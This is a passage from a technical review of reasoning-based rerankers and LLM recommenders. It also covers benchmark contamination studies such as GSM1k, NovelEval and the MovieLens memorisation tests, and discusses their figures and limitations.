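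Reasoning also made models more likely to answer "true". In Lu and colleagues' tests on MS MARCO, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning reranker accepted 35.9% of the relevant passages, compared with 25.5% for the direct reranker. But the reasoning reranker also accepted 14.5% of the irrelevant passages, compared with 5.8% for the direct one. Most of the 100 candidates in a typical list are irrelevant, so these false positives can take up many of the top positions.

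Chen and colleagues tried three repairs on Qwen3 models:

- Reinforcement learning for correct verdicts brought the reasoning models' accuracy up to the direct models' level in eight of nine comparisons, but their rankings were still worse in all nine.
- Training on grades from 0 to 4 improved both kinds of model on the TREC tests, and the direct ones stayed ahead by 2.0 to 11.3 points.
- Giving the finished reasoning to a separate scoring model left a gap of 0.4 to 7.9 points.

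One study suggests that text is too coarse to carry the relevance signal. A model's internal activations can register that one passage is slightly better than another, but the difference may disappear when the model writes out its judgement. To test this, the researchers trained a model to give its verdict both before and after reasoning. Ranking by the first verdict scored 72.7 on TREC 2019, while ranking by the second scored 68.2, even though the two verdicts were the same word.

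This fits their explanation but does not establish it. The model can still read the query and passage when it gives the later verdict, so it need not rely on the reasoning alone. It could also copy its earlier verdict, which would make it very confident whatever the reasoning contained.

### Queries where reasoning may help

In Jedidi and colleagues' study, the most consistent exception among BRIGHT's 12 sets was AoPS, where the task is to find solved problems that use the same theorem as a given olympiad problem. Reasoning helped there at all three model sizes, but the scores were very low. The largest model scored 5.9 with reasoning and 4.6 without it. On the same set, reasoning raised the score of Lu and colleagues' smaller pointwise model from 7.2 to 8.9 but lowered the larger one's from 12.0 to 9.3.

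Reasoning may also help with negation. On NevIR, which tests whether rankers understand negated statements, Rank1 with 7 billion parameters scored 65.1%, compared with 50.6% for monoT5. Reasoning rerankers have also done well on unfamiliar material. Rank-K, a listwise reranker with 32 billion parameters, averaged about 44 on machine-translated news articles from three languages, while RankZephyr averaged 28, below BM25. On TREC 2019, the two were less than two points apart. But Rank-K is more than four times the size of RankZephyr, and monoT5 is smaller and older than Rank1. Neither comparison includes a matched reranker that answers directly, so the higher scores cannot be attributed to reasoning.

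### Recommendation

A recommender may have more to infer because the user has not stated what they want. In one of R2Rank's examples, a user had bought family-friendly games and an accessory for the Nintendo Switch. The model rejected a game that ran only on the PlayStation 4 and did not suit the user's apparent tastes.

To test whether the reasoning helped, Zheng and colleagues told the model to give only its decision during reinforcement learning. The table shows nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

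| R2Rank | Musical instruments | Films and TV | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 54.5 | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| Reasoning first | 56.4 | 58.1 | 59.6 |

The paper also reports an improvement from 75.8 to 81.8 on the advertising platform, but the higher figure has the same fault as DeepSeek-R1's scores on video games. Combined with the paper's other scores, it implies that the correct item was in the top ten for about 121% of users.

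The gains on films and games are large, but the comparison may have favoured reasoning, because the model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's examples to write long explanations before the researchers suppressed them. A model trained from the start to answer directly, like those in the search experiments, might have done better. R2Rank may also avoid the problem with yes-or-no scores, because its separate scoring network can give different scores to two items that both deserve a "yes".

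*IRanker* (Feng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to reason about a list and remove the worst candidate, repeating until none was left. The model earned a reward of 1 each time it removed a wrong item. Rankings were scored by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right item's place, multiplied by 100. With 20 films, chance gives 18.0. The trained model scored 34.7, and the untrained model following the same procedure scored 22.0. A version trained to write the whole order at once scored 18.7, barely above chance. These results show that training and an easier question at each step helped, but they do not show whether the reasoning itself did.

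### What the reasoning costs

A direct pointwise reranker outputs a single word per passage. The R1 judgements used to train Rank1 average about 1,150 characters each, so reasoning at that length for each of 100 passages would take roughly 29,000 tokens per query.

Listwise reasoning is shorter because one text covers many passages. *Stop Overthinking* (Liu and Li, 2026) found that Rank-K wrote about 2,100 tokens per query when it started from BM25's results. Longer reasoning did not improve its ranking on TREC 2020, where nDCG@10 stayed around 64 as the average response grew from 835 to 5,131 tokens. Rank-K often gave an order, expressed doubt about it and then gave the same order again. Liu and Li trained it on its own shorter successful answers, which cut the tokens by 37% and changed the average score only from 52.5 to 52.3.

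Another way to reduce computation is to use reasoning only in training. In *TFRank*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on examples with and without reasoning, then had them rank without it. This reduced the output from hundreds of tokens per passage to a few. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 15.6 on BRIGHT this way and 10.5 when it wrote out its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning examples out of training lowered the score to 14.5, so they seem to have helped a little even when the model wrote no reasoning.

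A sliding window adds further waste, since the model reasons about the same query again in each window. In *QReason*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning ReasonRank, a listwise reasoning reranker, wrote for different windows was over 90% similar on average. They instead trained a small model to reason about the query once, before seeing any passages, and gave its reasoning to a reranker that answered directly. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on BRIGHT from 32.8 to 35.2. But the kind of reasoning mattered. GPT-4's reasoning about the query lowered Qwen3-30B's score from 34.5 to 31.9.

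The same tests used queries chosen because they need inference. ReasonRank, a specialised reasoning reranker with 32 billion parameters, scored 36.5 on them. Qwen3.5-35B, a newer general model not trained as a reranker, scored 35.5 when it gave only the order, without written reasoning.

*Re³Rank* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026), the latest attempt to improve ranking with reasoning, has a model reason about the query and all the candidates. Instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, it then scores each candidate by the model's attention to it during the reasoning. Attention varies continuously, so a somewhat relevant passage can get a middling score. The 4-billion-parameter model beat the best of 11 other rerankers by 3.1 points on average across nine benchmarks. If the yes-or-no verdict is what harms the ranking, a design like this should work, but beating other rerankers does not show how much of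 the gain comes from the reasoning.

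## Whether the tests were already in the training data

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from public test sets, which may also appear in the web text used to train language models. A model trained on a test question and its answer can get the question right without being able to do the task, a problem researchers call contamination. Outsiders could not search the training data of ChatGPT or GPT-4, so several groups looked for indirect evidence. They tested models on newly written questions, compared scores on older and newer datasets, or prompted models to reproduce the test data.

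### What contamination does to a score

Language models can store passages of their training data and repeat them word for word, as Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 in work that *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) describes. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the test questions and can solve a share $a$ of the others. Its score is then

$$S = c + (1-c)\,a,$$

which is $c(1-a)$ higher than it should be. If the model has memorised a tenth of the answers and can solve half of the remaining questions, it scores 55% instead of 50%. If it can solve 90% of them, the same memorisation adds only one point. Contamination is therefore hardest to detect in the strongest models, but it also distorts their scores least.

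How much contamination undermines a zero-shot claim depends on what the training data contained. If it included the test answers, the model's score on those questions is no evidence of ability, and the result is zero-shot only in the sense that the prompt contained no examples.

A model's training data may also include a dataset's text without its answers, such as the web passages used in a search test but not the labels showing which passages are relevant. Familiar text may be easier for the model to process, but it does not show the correct ranking. The claim of zero-shot ability still mostly holds, although the model might do worse on unfamiliar documents.

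Finally, the training data may include similar tasks, such as other maths problems with worked solutions. The score still measures how well the model handles new questions of that kind, but the model may have learned from examples. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) use that name for the presence of training examples of the tested task in the pretraining data, and they no longer count such a test as zero-shot. FLAN's developers guarded against this by holding out whole types of task from instruction tuning, but they did not remove examples from the pretraining text.

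### Datasets from before and after the training cut-off

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets, giving 192 model-dataset pairs. In 136 pairs, the dataset was older than the model's training cut-off, so the model could have seen it. In the other 56, the dataset came out after the cut-off.

Li and Flanigan checked whether each model beat the majority baseline on each dataset, meaning the score for always giving the most common answer. Models beat it significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt. Where Li and Flanigan found no possibility of task contamination, models rarely beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

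To test whether newer datasets were simply harder, Li and Flanigan compared the scores of smaller models fine-tuned on each dataset with the datasets' release dates and found no relation. They also left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, including GSM8K, so their results do not directly measure contamination in maths tests.

Some of the overall difference may also reflect a larger share of weaker models among the later pairs. Four of the 12 models had training data that ended in 2020 or earlier, and they account for half of the 56 later pairs but only about a quarter of the 136 earlier ones. Li and Flanigan avoided this problem by also comparing older and newer datasets within each model, and the difference remained significant at the 95% level.

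Researchers also looked for direct evidence that models had seen the tests. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, they counted how often each model's output exactly matched the dataset. Across models, the number of matches correlated strongly with accuracy, at 0.88. Part of this correlation could reflect ability, however, because a better model will also produce more exact matches by solving the problems.

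Li and Flanigan searched the fine-tuning data for two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, with mixed results. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of sentiment analysis, and the model outscored its base model, LLaMA, by 14.6 points on the sentiment test SST-2. But Alpaca also gained 24.2 points on CREPE, another of the datasets, for which they found no examples in its data, so instruction tuning can evidently raise scores for other reasons.

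### A new match for GSM8K

GSM8K, the primary-school maths test, had been public since 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a new test, GSM1k, designed to resemble GSM8K as closely as possible. A model whose GSM8K score depends on memorised answers should do worse on the new problems.

The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. They could not use language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer differed from it. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these to match the sizes of the answers in GSM8K.

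People could hardly tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K or 4.4 from GSM1k, so GSM1k was no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. Each prompt contained five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, so this was not a zero-shot test. The last column shows the change when the examples came from elsewhere and the answers had a slightly different format.

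| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 18.7 | 21.7 | +3.1 | −6.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |

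Several families of smaller models did consistently worse on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024 did about as well on both tests. Even the models with large drops could solve many problems they had never seen. Yi-6B-Chat, for example, scored 8 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than a third of them.

Results for single models are less reliable. DeepSeek-Math gained 3 points with one prompt and lost 6 with the other. Its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0% with the second prompt, probably because the scoring program had rejected correct answers in the wrong format.

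GPT-4o's result rules out a large inflation of its score but not extensive memorisation. It solved 92.9% of the new problems, so memorising 30% of GSM8K's answers would have raised its score there by only about 2 points. An effect of that size is hard to detect because the sampling error in the difference between the two tests is about 1 point.

To see whether memorisation explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Models that assigned the text higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training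 data.

Developers can also raise a benchmark score without training on the test itself. For example, they might collect training problems that resemble it, or save several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have contributed to the drops.

The leading models' scores on GSM1k are good evidence that they can solve new primary-school maths problems. The scores cannot show whether the models could do so without having seen many similar problems, because GSM1k was designed to resemble GSM8K, which includes thousands of public training problems with written solutions.

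### Kojima and colleagues' argument against memorisation

Kojima and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that they could not inspect the training data of the models they prompted to think step by step. They argued that memorisation was nevertheless unlikely because this prompt had greatly improved the scores of all the recent large models they tested, on both arithmetic and other tasks. They also noted that the published description of InstructGPT's training data gave no sign of special preparation for multi-step reasoning.

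The improvement is strong evidence that text-davinci-002 had not memorised the final answers to MultiArith. If it had, it should have been able to give them immediately, but it got most of them wrong unless it reasoned first. The improvement is weaker evidence against memorised worked solutions, since the phrase might help a model reproduce working from its training data. It is no evidence either way on whether the model was trained on similar problems.

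Two tests in "Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" provide better evidence because their exact questions are unlikely to have been in the training data. The researchers made the coin-flip and last-letter problems themselves, using randomly chosen names for the last-letter problems. Text-davinci-002 did much better on both tests with the phrase "Let's think step by step" than without it.

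Text-davinci-002's training data ended in June 2021, and GSM8K came out that October, so the model could not have learned its answers from the published dataset. But OpenAI created both, so the model could have been trained on an earlier internal copy. MultiArith dates from 2015 and could easily have been in the training data.

The description of InstructGPT's data is less useful because text-davinci-002 came after the models in the InstructGPT paper and used different fine-tuning data. Li and Flanigan found that text-davinci-002 scored higher on average than text-davinci-001 on datasets from before 2021 but lower on newer ones. They took this as a sign of contamination.

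### New questions for a search ranker

The RankGPT team was concerned that the standard search tests might have been in GPT-4's training data, so it built a new test called NovelEval. The test has 21 questions about events after GPT-4's release in sport, technology, film and other areas, such as which film won the 2023 Palme d'Or. The team used Google to find 20 passages for each question. Some searches used only a name from the question, which brought in passages on the right topic that did not contain the answer. People labelled 90 of the 420 passages as relevant, 40 as partially relevant and 290 as irrelevant.

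The team gave every ranker the same 20 passages for each question and shuffled their order for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows the results.

| Ranker | nDCG@1 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 33.33 | 55.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.19 | 75.71 |
| monoBERT | 78.57 | 77.27 |
| monoT5, 3 billion | 83.33 | 84.62 |
| GPT-4 | 85.71 | 90.45 |

GPT-4 could not have memorised relevance labels created after its training. Its score is therefore good evidence that it could rank passages about unfamiliar events, and it beat BM25 by far more than chance is likely to explain.

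Its lead over monoT5 is less certain. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* calls the lead significant, but it is based on only 21 questions. If the difference between the two rankers varied across questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 3.3 points, and a lead of 5.8 could be due to chance. The lead at nDCG@1 is even smaller. It equals the gain from ranking a relevant passage first, instead of a partially relevant one, on a single question.

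NovelEval also cannot show how much contamination raised GPT-4's scores on older tests. Its questions mostly ask for a single fact, and every ranker, including monoT5, scored higher on it than on TREC 2019. The difference between GPT-4's scores on the two tests would therefore reflect how hard each test is as well as any contamination.

The team also tested whether GPT-4 already knew the answers. It answered none of the questions correctly, perhaps partly because it refused to answer some. One question was where the 2023 FA Cup final took place, and a model could guess Wembley from earlier finals. GPT-4 may therefore have had useful background knowledge even though the events were new.

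Qin and colleagues chose the Flan models for their pairwise ranking experiments partly because Google had documented the models' instruction-tuning data. That data included no ranking tasks and no relevance labels from the tests. It did include a question-answering task based on MS MARCO, which shares its passages with the TREC tests, but Qin and colleagues pointed out that the TREC queries and labels were different. There was no sign that the models had been trained on the test labels.

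Qin and colleagues avoided the phrase "zero-shot" so as not to overstate their results. They also argued that contamination could not explain why pairwise ranking beat pointwise ranking, because they had tested both on the same model. This is a good argument for the method, but a weaker one for comparisons with GPT-4, whose training data are unknown.

### How much of MovieLens the models had memorised

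MovieLens-1M, the film dataset that Hou and colleagues used, is one of the most common tests in recommender system research. *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* (Di Palma, Merra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models could reproduce the dataset's contents.

The dataset consists of three files. One lists the films by number, another gives each user's gender, age, occupation and postcode, and the third records who rated which film. The researchers showed a model a few correct entries and then asked it to complete a new one. It had to return the exact title for a film's number and all the personal details for a user's number. For ratings, it received a user's number and current film and had to return the number of that user's next film. The researchers did not test whether it could reproduce the rating itself.

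The table shows the percentage of entries each model reproduced. The last column shows how well each model recommended films to the same users, measured as nDCG@10 multiplied by 100. In the recommendation test, each model received most of a user's history and named 50 films, without a list of candidates to choose from.

| Model | Films | Users | Next films | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
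| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 16.5 | 9.4 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.5 | 17.4 | 8.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 7.7 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.7 | 13.3 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.9 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 15.1 | 15.3 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8.0 | 15.8 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.7 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 5.7 |

GPT-4o could match four fifths of the film numbers to their titles, which is very hard to explain unless the training data included the film file or a copy of its contents. It recalled 89% of the most popular fifth of films and 64% of the least popular fifth.

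The evidence about users' choices is less clear. A model might sometimes guess the right next film because it is popular or often watched after the current one. Di Palma and colleagues did not run the same test on a dataset the models could not have seen, which would have shown how often such guesses succeed.

They concluded that recommendation accuracy was closely tied to memorisation, because models that recalled more tended to recommend better. However, the link is strongest for the least useful information. Across the nine models, Kendall's tau between accuracy and the share of films recalled is 0.61, but knowing a film's number in the dataset does not help a model that receives only titles. Tau is only 0.28 for the share of next films recalled, even though knowing what users watched next could give away the answers.

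Llama-3.3 70B is the clearest exception, because it recalled the fewest next films but had the second-highest recommendation score. More capable models may be better at both recalling text and recommending films, which would produce a correlation even if memorisation did not improve the recommendations.

GPT-4o also scored much higher than the trained recommenders in the study, the best of which reached 3.6. Di Palma and colleagues warned that memorisation may inflate such results, but the baselines may also explain part of the gap. A list of popular films put a correct one first only about twice as often as a random list did, whereas in Hou and colleagues' test, ranking by popularity did more than four times as well as chance. The two tests differ, but trained recommenders that barely improve on random choices are a weak standard for judging a language model.

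Contamination probably doesn't change the main conclusion of Hou and colleagues' study. Any memorised answers would have improved GPT-3.5's MovieLens score, but the model still did no better than ranking films by popularity and much worse than SASRec. Their prompts also left out the user's number, which the 2025 test supplied. Contamination is a greater concern in studies where a language model outperforms other methods on MovieLens.

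Di Palma and colleagues wrote all their prompts by hand, so they may have missed some of what the models had memorised. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) tests other methods on the same dataset, including automated ones and jailbreaking, which uses prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. Fine-tuning a model to recommend can also cause memorisation, and *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026) studies how much such memorisation contributes to a model's top recommendations.

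### Fresh and private tests

A test built from recent events becomes less useful as new models are trained on later data. Models trained after mid-2023 may have seen the answers to NovelEval's questions, and its creators recommended replacing the questions regularly. Abdallah and colleagues took the same approach in their 2025 test, where GPT-4o roughly matched the trained rankers on new material. GPT-4o's lead over monoT5 was much smaller than GPT-4's on NovelEval, but the two tests also used different models and ranking methods.

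A test can stay useful for longer if it is kept private. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the GSM1k questions in 2024. They promised to release them by June 2025, or earlier if open models reached 95%, because they expected primary-school maths to be too easy by then to tell new models apart.

Sending a private test's questions to a commercial model exposes them, since the company could train on them. Li and Flanigan suspected that this had happened with FOMC, a dataset of statements about US monetary policy. The dataset came out after the training cut-off for the GPT-3 models, but later versions did unusually well on it. Its creators had tried it on GPT-3 models before publishing it, and OpenAI may have used the data from those experiments. Zhang and colleagues kept some finished problems back from every model in case GSM1k leaked in the same way.

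Writing new tests by hand is expensive. GSM1k cost about $180,000, including the checks on its difficulty. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* produced its maths problems more cheaply by having Claude write them. This method can supply new questions for each generation of models, but the questions may resemble text that Claude and similar models were trained on. They also need checking, since most of Claude's problems failed the filter for ambiguity.
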